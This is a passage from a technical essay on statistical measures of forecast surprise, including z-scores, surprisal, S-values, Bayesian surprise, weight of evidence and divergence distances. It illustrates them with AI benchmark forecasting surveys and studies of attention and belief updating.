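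Disagreement may be a larger part of the total for AI. In the survey that Adamczewski analysed, the middle half of researchers gave between a 1% and a 60% chance that full automation of human work would be feasible by 2048. When forecasters are this divided, the spread of medians can be wider than any one person's uncertainty, but it's narrower than the pooled forecast. A confidence interval for the average forecast is even less suitable, because it shrinks as more people answer, even though the future is no easier to predict. Surveying 40,000 people instead of 400 would make it ten times narrower.

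*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) avoids the confusion by calculating each statistic from a single forecaster's distribution and only then averaging across forecasters. For a survey like AI Digest's, that means calculating a z-score for each respondent who gave an interval, then taking the median or average of those z-scores.

### From z-scores to surprisal

For a normal forecast, surprisal follows directly from the z-score. The density of the forecast at the result is

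p(x) = e^(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π))

and minus its natural logarithm is

−ln p(x) = ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2

The first term is the same for every result, so surprisal is a constant plus z²/2 nats, or 0.72z² bits. A result 2 standard deviations from the centre has 2.9 bits more surprisal than one at the centre, and a result 4 standard deviations away has 11.5 bits more.

Under a normal forecast, a result's surprisal is z²/2 nats plus a constant that depends on the standard deviation. The expected surprisal, or entropy, is half a nat plus the same constant. The result's surprisal therefore exceeds its expected value by (z² − 1)/2 nats, whatever the unit of measurement. A result exactly one standard deviation from the centre is as surprising as the forecaster should have expected.

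However, the constant matters when we compare forecasters, because it grows with σ. Suppose three people predict 62% on Cybench with standard deviations of 5, 20 and 80 points (ignoring the ceiling), and the model scores 82%. Their z-scores are 4, 1 and 0.25. The second forecast has the lowest surprisal, even though the third has the smallest z-score. The first has 8.8 bits more surprisal than the second, and the third has 1.3 bits more. For a given miss, surprisal is lowest when σ equals the size of the miss. Forecasters can make any z-score small by being vague, which is why tournaments don't grade people on z-scores.

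### Heavy tails

The z²/2 rule depends on the normal curve's very thin tails. The Student t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, especially when a number called the degrees of freedom is small. The table compares a normal forecast with a Student t forecast with 3 degrees of freedom. Distances are measured in units of each curve's scale, which sets its width. For the normal curve, the scale is the standard deviation. Surprisal is given in bits above its value for a result at the centre.

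| Distance from centre | Chance of a larger miss, normal | Extra bits, normal | Chance of a larger miss, Student t | Extra bits, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.7 | 39% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 2.9 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 6.5 | 5.8% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 11.5 | 2.8% | 5.3 |

The normal and Student t curves are close at a distance of 1, but at 4 a larger miss in either direction is about 440 times as likely under the Student t. Going from 4 to 8 would add 35 bits of surprisal under the normal and fewer than 4 under the Student t.

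The standard deviation of this Student t is 1.73 scale units, and working from percentiles gives a third width. Suppose a forecaster uses the Student t to report an 80% interval, and a reader assumes that the curve is normal. For a result 4 scale units out, the reader calculates a z-score of 3.1 and a 0.17% chance of a larger miss. Under the Student t, that chance is 2.8%, sixteen times as high. The reader couldn't have detected the error from the interval, because two percentiles aren't enough to determine how heavy the tails are.

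Physicists and medical researchers have good data on how often large z-scores occur, because they often measure the same quantity many times and state an uncertainty each time. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by its combined uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors normal, about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ by more than 5 combined uncertainties. The actual shares were 2.0% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 12% when different laboratories tested the same samples. Student t distributions with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom fitted best. Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, similarly estimated 2.6 ± 0.9 degrees of freedom from 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles.

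Bailey attributes much of the excess to mistakes and to causes that nobody had thought of. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, for instance, physicists discovered only after years of operation that stray current from electric railways was disturbing the magnets. AI forecasters also face causes they haven't thought of, and they can't repeat the experiment to find them, though forecasting errors could behave differently from measurement errors. A z-score of 4 in an AI forecast is therefore better evidence that the forecaster's curve was too thin than that a 1-in-16,000 event happened.

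### Percentiles and coverage

The percentile of a result is the forecast probability of that result or anything lower. For a normal forecast, a z-score of 1 is the 84th percentile and a z-score of 2 is about the 98th. Unlike a z-score, the percentile is the same whether the result is measured in dollars or in doublings, as long as the forecast doesn't change. If the forecaster has stated the whole distribution, the percentile can also be calculated without assuming the distribution's shape.

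For example, Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* was a thinly traded prediction market on the survey's RE-Bench question. At one point it gave a 40% probability to scores below 1.0, 19% to scores from 1.0 to 1.2, and the rest to higher scores. The result of 1.13 was at about the 52nd percentile of that forecast, but its surprisal was still 2.4 bits because the market had spread its probability over six score ranges.

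A central result can be more surprising than that if the forecast has two peaks. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two trends and gives half the probability to a normal curve centred at −2 and half to one centred at +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A result of 0 is at the 50th percentile and has a z-score of zero, but its surprisal is 9.5 bits higher than it would be under a single normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the whole forecast.

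Over many forecasts, the percentiles of the results show whether a forecaster's distributions are the right width. If they are, the results fall evenly across the percentiles, and 80% of them fall inside the 80% intervals. The share of results that fall inside the intervals is called coverage. For the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI reports coverage of 86% to 87% for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 76.5% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and 57.7% for revenue. (The OSWorld figure may still refer to the original result of 66.3%.) Across all 906 intervals, coverage was about 77%, close to the 80% target.

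Coverage on one question is weak evidence about calibration, because all the respondents faced the same result. If they had all given the same interval, coverage would have been either 0% or 100%. But it does help show how large the misses were relative to the respondents' stated uncertainty. More than half of the people who gave an interval included $30.4 billion in it, even though Epoch AI calls the revenue underestimate the most striking result of the survey. If their forecasts were roughly normal on some scale, the typical z-score among them was below 1.28. Z-scores can't be calculated for the two-thirds of respondents who gave no interval, and they may have been more or less confident.

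### Tail probabilities in bits

A tail probability is the chance that the forecast gave to a result at least as extreme as the actual one. Statisticians know it as a p-value when the forecast comes from a hypothesis they are testing. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, recommend converting it to bits:

S = −log₂ p

They call this the S-value and explain it with coin tosses. A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, is 4.3 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin. Converting to bits also shows that the same difference between p-values can represent very different amounts of evidence, which is easy to miss from the p-values alone. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (Rovetta, 2026) points out that going from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits of evidence against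 a hypothesis, while going from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only 0.05 bits.

Calculating an S-value takes less information than calculating surprisal. If we know only that a result fell outside someone's central 80% interval, the two-sided tail probability is below 20% and the S-value is above 2.3 bits. Of the forecasters who gave intervals, 42% missed on revenue, so each of them had an S-value above 2.3 bits.

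Forecasters should choose between a one-tailed and a two-tailed test before the result is known. In a normal forecast, the most extreme 5% of results start 1.64 standard deviations above the mean if only high results count, and 1.96 above or below it if low ones count too. Greenland and Rafi (2020) say in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* that physicists convert even a two-sided p-value of 0.05 into 1.64 "sigmas", so the same number of sigmas can mean different things in different fields. They also warn that testing a model on data that has already shaped it pulls the p-value towards 0.5. If forecasters adjust a forecast after hearing rumours of the score, it will look better calibrated than the original was.

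The S-value uses the same formula as surprisal but applies it to a tail probability, which includes results that didn't occur. Suppose two forecasters both gave 4% to a score between 80% and 90%, but one gave 1% to anything higher and the other gave 16%. If the model scores 85%, both have a surprisal of 4.6 bits. Their upper tail probabilities are 5% and 20%, so their S-values are 4.3 and 2.3 bits. The difference comes entirely from scores above 90%, which the model did not reach. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected to p-values on these grounds in the 1930s. But someone who wants to know whether a forecast was too low may reasonably care how much probability the forecaster gave to higher scores.

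A low S-value doesn't mean the forecast was good, since a very vague forecast gets low S-values almost whatever happens. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, also cautions that a lack of evidence against a hypothesis isn't necessarily evidence for it, because a fault in some other assumption may hide a conflict between the hypothesis and the data.

S-values can't just be added up, either. A correct forecast still has an average S-value of 1.44 bits, so four independent results average 5.8 bits even if the forecaster made no error. Greenland and Rafi therefore compare the total with the totals that correct forecasts would produce. For K independent results, twice the sum in nats follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. If we still assume independence, this comparison lowers the previous section's totals from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament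 from 15.0 to 7.0 bits for the superforecasters and from 9.0 to 2.9 bits for the experts. If the experts' forecasts were correct, they would do at least this badly about 13% of the time, so the four results are weak evidence against them.

### The largest miss out of many

People rarely discuss a random benchmark. They discuss the one with the most dramatic result, and the more benchmarks there are, the more dramatic that result will be. If a forecaster gives correct 95% intervals for 20 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one result falls outside is

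1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A result with a p-value of 0.05 has 4.3 bits if it was the only result. If it was the most extreme of 20, it has 0.6 bits, because at least one of 20 results will be that extreme 64% of the time. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 20 at 5%, the threshold for each benchmark has to rise from 1.96 to 3.0 standard deviations. Particle physicists search through enormous numbers of possible signals, and Bailey recounts that they settled on 5 standard deviations after many apparent discoveries failed to hold up.

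A higher threshold works only if the tails are as thin as the forecaster assumed. With normal forecasts, the chance that at least one of 20 results falls more than 4 scale units from the forecast's center is about 0.1%. With a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, it's 43%.

Benchmarks aren't independent, though. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are correlated with those on the survey's other benchmarks. If 20 results were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one falling outside its 95% interval would be only 5%, and then all 20 would fall outside. For real benchmarks, the chance is between 5% and the 64% for independent results.

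The correction also requires knowing how many results could have been chosen. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked people to register their expectations in advance, so its list of seven numerical questions was fixed before anyone knew which forecasts would fail. A respondent with correct 80% intervals would miss 1.4 of the seven on average, and would have a 79% chance of missing at least one if the results were independent. So if someone missed only the revenue question, their number of misses is no reason to think their intervals were too narrow.

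## Bayesian surprise: how much the result changes belief

Two forecasters who publish the same prediction for different reasons get the same surprisal and z-score for any result. In the opening section's example, a benchmark score of 83% raised one forecaster's belief in fast progress from 25% to 75% and the other's from 25% to only 30%. Bayesian surprise measures the change from each forecaster's prior to their posterior, which is 0.79 bits for the first and 0.009 bits for the second.

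### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951 as a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over the same list of hypotheses, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

In Bayesian surprise, p is the posterior and q is the prior. Suppose someone gives 50% to each of two hypotheses, and a result moves them to 90% and 10%. Each hypothesis contributes one term:

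| | Prior | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior | Logarithm | Posterior × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | −2.32 | −0.23 |
| Total | | | | | 0.53 bits |

The hypothesis that lost probability has a negative term, but the total is never negative. This follows from the logarithmic score. Someone who believes p and reports q expects D(p‖q) more bits of surprisal than if they reported p, and no report has a lower expected surprisal than p. So the person's new beliefs imply an average of 0.53 extra bits of surprisal if they keep using the old 50/50. The divergence is zero only if the result leaves their beliefs unchanged.

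If a result proves a hypothesis, the Bayesian surprise is the surprisal of that hypothesis under the prior. This is 1 bit if the prior probability was 50% and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

The order of the two distributions matters. The change in the table is 0.53 bits measured from posterior to prior, but 0.74 bits measured from prior to posterior. The gap widens when a result nearly rules out a hypothesis. Going from 50% to 99.9% is 0.99 bits from posterior to prior and 3.98 bits from prior to posterior. If the posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, the prior-to-posterior figure is infinite.

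For the same reason, adding the Bayesian surprises of successive results doesn't give the overall change in belief. If a company withdraws the result and the person returns to 50/50, the second change is 0.74 bits. The two changes total 1.27 bits, though the person now believes what they believed at the start.

### From Lindley to Itti and Baldi

The idea predates the term "Bayesian surprise". In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the information in an experiment by how much the experimenter expects it to reduce the entropy of their beliefs. He intended the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) applies the same idea to a single result, defining information gain as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior.

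For single results, this differs from Bayesian surprise. The table shows both for the first forecaster, who initially gave fast progress a 25% probability.

| | Score below 60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Belief in fast progress afterwards | 4% | 12.5% | 44% | 75% |
| Surprisal (bits) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
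| Fall in entropy (bits) | 0.59 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0 |

A score in the top band reverses the forecaster's opinion but leaves the entropy unchanged, because someone at 75% is exactly as unsure as someone at 25%. A score in the seventies leaves the forecaster less certain than before, so the entropy rises. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, rejected the difference in entropies because it can be negative, and proposed a KL divergence between prior and posterior instead.

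However, the last two rows of the table both average 0.25 bits when weighted by the forecast probabilities. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) writes Lindley's criterion both as an expected fall in entropy and as an expected KL divergence from posterior to prior.

Baldi's formula runs in the opposite direction, from prior to posterior. Itti and Baldi switched to posterior to prior in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005). The abstract of their 2009 journal paper with the same title describes surprise as a difference between posterior and prior beliefs, which fits either formula. Later writers use both directions. Modirshanechi and colleagues use prior to posterior and cite Baldi's 2002 paper, while *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses posterior to prior.

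Baldi considered the asymmetry unimportant in most cases, and it is unimportant for small changes. The second forecaster's move from 25% to 30% gives 0.009 bits in both directions. But only the posterior-to-prior version averages to Lindley's measure. In the table's example, the other version averages 0.32 bits instead of 0.25. Reports of Bayesian surprise should therefore state which direction they use.

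### Television snow

Baldi's main example was the random flicker on an old television with no signal, which is dull to watch but carries a lot of information by Shannon's measure. Suppose the screen has 300,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability. Every frame then has a surprisal of 300,000 bits, far more than a frame of an ordinary programme, because neighbouring pixels in a programme tend to match.

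The first frame of snow changes the viewer's beliefs. If the viewer had thought there was a 1% chance of losing the signal, and the frame makes it nearly certain, the Bayesian surprise is about 6.6 bits. Baldi suggests that the snow might mean a storm, an earthquake, a toddler playing with the set or a military coup. After a few seconds the viewer expects random pixels. Each new frame is as improbable as the last, but it barely changes the viewer's beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is practically zero.

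Similarly, an ordinary bridge hand barely changes beliefs about the dealer, but the thirteen spades in the earlier example turned a one-in-a-million suspicion into near certainty, a Bayesian surprise of about 20 bits.

The snow is uninformative only about this viewer's questions. An engineer who suspects that one pixel is stuck on white learns something from every frame, because that pixel is twice as likely to be white if it is stuck.

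Most learning tapers off more gradually than this. Baldi calculated that when someone estimates a fixed quantity from observations, the surprise of each new observation is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. So the hundredth observation typically changes beliefs about a tenth as much as the tenth.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts what catches people's attention. Eight people aged 23 to 32 watched clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts while a device tracked their eyes. The 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total, and four people watched each one. The recordings contained 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

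A program described every small patch of the video with 72 detectors for simple features such as colour, orientation and motion. It calculated the surprise at each patch by measuring how far a new frame shifted the probabilities of different models of that patch. A blinking light on a still background therefore counted as surprising only at first.

Itti and Baldi found that 72% of saccades went to locations with more surprise than average. When all four viewers looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. They also compared surprise with five other measures by how well each separated the places people looked at from random points. Surprise scored nearly 20% better than the runner-up, which detected visual outliers, and 60% better than the best measure based on still images. The later paper *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) reports a score of 0.7 for surprise on a scale where chance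 is 0.5. Simple contrast scored 0.6, and the agreement between human viewers was 0.8.

This is good evidence that a surprise map of this kind predicts gaze, but much weaker evidence about how to define surprise. The 2005 paper didn't compare the map with surprisal calculated from the same models of the same patches, or with the divergence in the other direction. The program may have succeeded more because of its feature detectors and the way its response to repeated patterns faded than because of the formula. Itti and Baldi also say that the program measured only low-level visual surprise. It had no information about what viewers believed about the news or sport they were watching.

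The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the comparisons. With eight viewers, p-values that small can't account for differences between viewers, so they don't show that the ranking would hold for other people.

### Is it the only consistent definition?

Itti and Baldi call their definition "the only consistent formulation under minimal axiomatic assumptions". They start from the theorem that reasoning consistently about uncertainty requires using probabilities and updating them with Bayes' rule. Data then affect a reasoner by turning a prior into a posterior, so surprise should be a distance between the two. Itti and Baldi say KL divergence is the best choice because it has well-known theoretical advantages, such as giving the same answer in any units.

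The theorem is about probabilities, though, and doesn't define surprise. Someone who thinks of surprise as the failure of a prediction can accept every axiom and still use surprisal, which also comes from consistent probabilities. Even if we agree that surprise is a change of belief, the theorem doesn't determine which formula to use. In a 2002 paper, Baldi chose the reverse divergence for the same theoretical reasons and noted that the measure could also be made symmetric. Several other distances, compared in a later section, would also fit.

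Modirshanechi and colleagues report no consensus on how to define surprise. Similarly, Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of an experiment's information, and sets out minimum requirements that any such measure must meet.

A better argument for the KL divergence from posterior to prior is that it follows from the logarithmic score. If we grade beliefs about the hypotheses with that score, the Bayesian surprise is how much people expect, given their new beliefs, that updating improved their score. José Bernardo justified Lindley's measure in a similar way in 1979. The argument also fixes the direction of the divergence, but it works only for people who accept the logarithmic score. The Brier score would lead to a measure based on squared differences instead.

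### Surprise and updating in the brain

In everyday life, improbable events and changes of belief usually occur together, so it is hard to study them separately. In *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013) designed a task that separates them. Seventeen people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, then moved their eyes as quickly as possible to a dot that appeared somewhere on a circle around it. For 10 to 20 trials in a row, most dots appeared near the same place, so people could learn where to expect the next one.

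Two kinds of dot broke the pattern. A dot in a new colour marked the start of a new run at a new location, and participants knew to expect more dots there. A grey dot was a one-off that could appear anywhere, and participants knew that it did not help predict later trials. Both kinds could land in improbable places, but only a dot in a new colour gave participants a reason to change their beliefs.

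The participants' eyes took longer to reach the target on both kinds of trial. On the trial after a grey dot, they took 408 milliseconds, about the same as the 402 milliseconds for ordinary trials, so the grey dots don't seem to have changed the participants' expectations. The participants also looked longer at the first dot of a new run than at a grey dot.

The researchers then used a model of an ideal learner to calculate each trial's surprisal and KL divergence, and compared both with brain scans. Surprisal correlated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the head that helps to plan eye movements. KL divergence correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the frontal lobes. Pupils widened with surprisal and, slightly later, narrowed with KL divergence. A second experiment with 18 people found the same pattern in the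 pupils.

O'Reilly and colleagues calculated the divergence between old and new predictions of where dots would appear, rather than between beliefs about hypotheses, so their measure isn't quite Bayesian surprise as defined here. They also call it "updating" and reserve "surprise" for surprisal. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* describes this as a continuing disagreement over names, and follows Itti and Baldi in calling the divergence Bayesian surprise.

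O'Reilly and colleagues show that people can react to an improbable event and then, correctly, keep their earlier beliefs. This behavioural result is more secure than the evidence about which brain regions respond to surprise and which to updating. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that two studies linked the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate to updating, but a third linked it to surprise and found no region that responded to updating alone.

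### What the figure depends on

The same evidence produces different amounts of Bayesian surprise in people with different priors. In the first forecaster's model, a score in the top band is nine times as probable if progress is fast. For someone who initially gave fast progress a 25% probability, that score produces 0.79 bits of Bayesian surprise. Someone who started at 90% moves to 98.8%, a surprise of 0.10 bits, and someone who started at one in a million has a surprise of only about 0.00002 bits. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes this as a weakness. It uses the discovery of the J particle in physics to argue that a firm enough prior can make a real discovery look like a mere anomaly.

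Bayesian surprise also depends on which hypotheses the forecaster lists. Suppose the first forecaster divides the 25% for fast progress equally between "fast at every company" and "fast only at the leading company". The 83% comes from a smaller company, and a score that high has a probability of 80% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. The average of the two is still 45%, so the forecast doesn't change and belief in fast progress still rises to 75%. But the forecaster has also learned that the progress is probably widespread, so the Bayesian surprise is 1.17 bits instead of 0.79.

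Dividing hypotheses more finely can raise the Bayesian surprise but can't lower it, so a published figure means little without the list of hypotheses. A hypothesis that isn't on the list can't gain probability, however well it explains the result. Baldi warns that surprise can be low even when the model is poor, because the data may contain no further information about the models under consideration.

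Bayesian surprise is the same whether a forecaster describes the pace of progress in doublings per year or in months per doubling. Switching between the two changes the prior and posterior densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the divergence. The fall in entropy for a single result, however, would change.

If the prior and posterior are both normal distributions, there is a simple formula. With a prior standard deviation of σ₀, a posterior standard deviation of σ₁ and a shift of Δ in the mean, the Bayesian surprise in nats is

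ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (σ₁² + Δ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

The two forecasters in the opening section predicted the same time horizon, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and then saw a result two doublings above the centre. One forecaster had 0.8 doublings of ignorance about the trend and 0.6 of noise. This forecaster raises the estimate of the trend by 1.28 doublings, and its standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.48, which gives a Bayesian surprise of 2.1 bits. The other had 0.6 of ignorance and 0.8 of noise, and raises the estimate by 0.72 doublings, which gives 1.1 bits.

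If the result had been exactly at the centre of the forecast, the figures would be 0.28 and 0.06 bits. Neither forecaster would change the estimate, but both would be surer of it. So a result with a z-score of zero can still change what people believe.

### What a forecaster can expect before the release

Before a release, nobody knows how large the Bayesian surprise will be, but a forecaster can calculate its average over the possible results. This average is the mutual information between the result and the hypothesis:

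I = Σ p(x) × D(posterior after x ‖ prior)

Expected Bayesian surprise is Lindley's measure again. We can also calculate it as the entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy of the results under each hypothesis, which for the first forecaster is 1.93 − 1.68 = 0.25 bits. Of this forecaster's 1.93 bits of uncertainty about the score, only 0.25 come from not knowing whether progress is fast, and the rest is noise. The second forecaster is equally uncertain about the score but expects to learn only 0.002 bits about progress from it.

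Scientists widely use mutual information to choose experiments, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). It would work equally well for choosing which benchmarks to watch. As the second forecaster's benchmark shows, the scores that are hardest to predict aren't necessarily the most informative.

Although a forecaster can expect some change of belief, the average change is zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the first forecaster's four possible posteriors average

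0.35 × 3.6% + 0.30 × 12.5% + 0.20 × 43.75% + 0.15 × 75% = 25%

which is the prior. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, follows directly from Bayes' rule. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have reason to believe in fast progress more strongly, and should raise the prior now. It also means that if a high score would count in favour of fast progress, some lower score has to count against it.

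Under the rule, confidence can be more likely to fall than to rise. The first forecaster has a 65% chance of seeing a score below 70% and becoming less confident in fast progress. The other 35% of the time, confidence rises by enough to balance the falls.

The rule also limits how often large changes in belief should happen. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 5% probability can expect to reach 90% at most 5.6% of the time (0.05/0.9), because otherwise their average posterior would be above 5%. This holds however many results come in.

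People who follow AI sometimes find that release after release moves their beliefs in the same direction. A well-calibrated forecaster should see this when a hypothesis they thought unlikely turns out to be right, because the rule averages over everything the forecaster thought possible, while only one hypothesis is true. If progress really is fast, the first forecaster's belief in it will rise to an average of 51% after one score, and if progress is slow, it will fall to an average of 16%. A run of changes in one direction may also mean that the forecaster broke the rule, by starting with too low a prior or by updating too little each time.

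## Other measures of a change of belief

Bayesian surprise can be tiny even when a result nearly rules out a hypothesis. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that AI progress has stalled. If it has, the next flagship model has a 0.1% chance of setting a record on some benchmark; otherwise it has a 99% chance. If the model sets the record, the probability of a stall falls from 1% to about 0.001%, but the Bayesian surprise is only 0.014 bits. The surprisal is also low, at 0.03 bits, because the overall probability of a record was 98%.

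This happens because the KL divergence, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, averages log ratios using one of the two distributions as weights. In the divergence from posterior to prior, the weights are the posterior probabilities, so a hypothesis that has lost nearly all its probability contributes very little.

### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence shows the change that the average hides. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and so the amount by which the result x shifts the log-odds of a hypothesis H:

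W = log₂ [p(x|H) / p(x|not H)]

For the stall hypothesis, this is log₂(0.001/0.99), or about −10 bits. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 always adds one bit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out that the log-odds scale doesn't compress differences near 0% and 100%.

Alan Turing used the measure in 1940 and 1941 to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, describes the work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979). Turing used base-10 logarithms and called the unit a ban, after the town of Banbury, where the printed worksheets came from. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, and one bit is about three decibans. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence people can perceive. One deciban raises a probability of 50% to about 56%.

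With two hypotheses, the weight of evidence doesn't depend on the prior. In the first forecaster's model, a top-band score provides 3.2 bits of evidence for fast progress, whether its prior probability is 25%, 90% or one in a million. The Bayesian surprise in those three cases ranges from 0.79 bits to 0.00002 bits.

Weights also add up, so the weight of two results together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. In the earlier example, where the company withdrew a result, the weights of +3.2 and −3.2 bits cancel, unlike the Bayesian surprises.

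With three or more hypotheses, a weight of evidence means little unless the rival hypothesis is named. For example, one forecaster divided fast progress into "fast at every company" and "fast only at the leading company". The smaller company's score of 83% favours "fast at every company" by 4 bits over slow progress but by only 3 bits over "fast only at the leading company". It favours "fast at every company" by 3.8 bits over both rivals together, a figure that depends on how the forecaster divided the prior between them. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) says that weights are mainly for discriminating between pairs of hypotheses.

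Even strong evidence can favour a false hypothesis. Turing showed that if the weight of evidence for the true hypothesis is normally distributed, its variance is twice its mean when measured in nats. A test that gives an average of 3 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis therefore has a standard deviation of 2.9 bits and a 15% chance of favouring the false one.

Weight of evidence has another drawback as a way to choose which future results to watch. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) repeats an objection from earlier forecasting research that likelihood ratios ignore the chance that the event will happen. An event that would settle a question is of little use as an indicator if it has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

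### Reverse, bounded and symmetric measures

The KL divergence from prior to posterior weights each log ratio by the prior probability. For the fall in the stall hypothesis's probability, it is 0.085 bits, six times the Bayesian surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that this reverse divergence can also be calculated without the posterior, by averaging the result's surprisal under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior, and subtracting its surprisal under the whole forecast. Here that gives 0.114 − 0.029 = 0.085 bits.

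The reverse divergence suits someone who worries about dismissing a hypothesis too quickly, but it is sensitive to very small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If a stalled field had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the record instead of one in a thousand, the reverse divergence would rise from 0.085 to 0.18 bits, while the Bayesian surprise would stay at about 0.014. If the chance were zero, the reverse divergence would be infinite. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) encountered this problem when comparing the probabilities of possible worlds with and without some event. The event has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, so the paper rejected KL divergence and suggested looking for a bounded measure.

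Total variation is the simplest bounded measure. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |posterior − prior|

The total variation distance between the old and new beliefs is the largest change in the probability of any group of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, it is the number of percentage points by which the belief moved.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence keeps the logarithms but compares both distributions with their midpoint m, the average of prior and posterior:

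JS = ½ D(posterior‖m) + ½ D(prior‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prior and the posterior is the same in both directions. It can't exceed 1 bit, because m, the average of the two distributions, gives each hypothesis at least half the probability that either one gives it. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to draw a hypothesis from the prior or the posterior. The divergence is the average amount of information that the hypothesis gives about the result of the toss.

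| Change of belief | Log-odds (bits) | KL, posterior to prior | KL, prior to posterior | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | +3.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 50 points | 0.19 |
| 1% to 0.001% | −10 | 0.014 | 0.085 | 1 point | 0.005 |
| 0.1% to 1% | +3.3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.9 points | 0.003 |
| 50% to 0% | −∞ | 1 | ∞ | 50 points | 0.31 |

Which of the middle rows is the larger change depends on which KL column is used. The bounded measures are convenient for averaging over many forecasters, since one person who has ruled something out can't make the average infinite. But changes in small probabilities barely affect them. Total variation is almost exactly the same for a fall from 1% to 0.001% as for a fall from 51% to 50%.

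### Wasserstein distance

None of these measures depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of one third to each of 2030, 2035 and 2060 as the year when AI reaches some milestone. One result might move 20 percentage points from 2035 to 2030, and another might move the same amount from 2035 to 2060. Every measure in the table gives the two changes the same value.

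The Wasserstein distance multiplies each portion of probability moved by how far it moves and adds up the results, using whichever way of turning one distribution into the other gives the smallest total. The distance is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year for the first change and 0.2 × 25 = 5 years for the second. If a whole forecast moves three years earlier without changing shape, the distance is three years. This makes it the most natural measure for timeline forecasts.

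Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, recommend a version called Wasserstein-2, which averages the squared distances and takes the square root. For normal distributions, it depends only on the means and standard deviations:

W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²)

A forecast that moves from 2040 to 2037, while its standard deviation shrinks from 6 years to 5, has moved 3.2 years.

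Mikhaeil and Green apply this measure to four experiments on whether lawn signs win votes for a candidate. They start from a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first experiment's estimate was only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, but it changed the belief by 4.0 points, mostly by narrowing it. The third experiment's estimate was the only one to reach two standard errors, but it changed the belief by only 0.8 points.

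The formula treats a shift in the mean and a narrowing of the belief as interchangeable. In another of their examples, a belief with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 changes either to mean 5 and standard deviation 2.5, or to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is 9.0 in both cases, though only the first change moves the best estimate. The Bayesian surprise would be 1.5 bits for the first change and 2.6 bits for the second.

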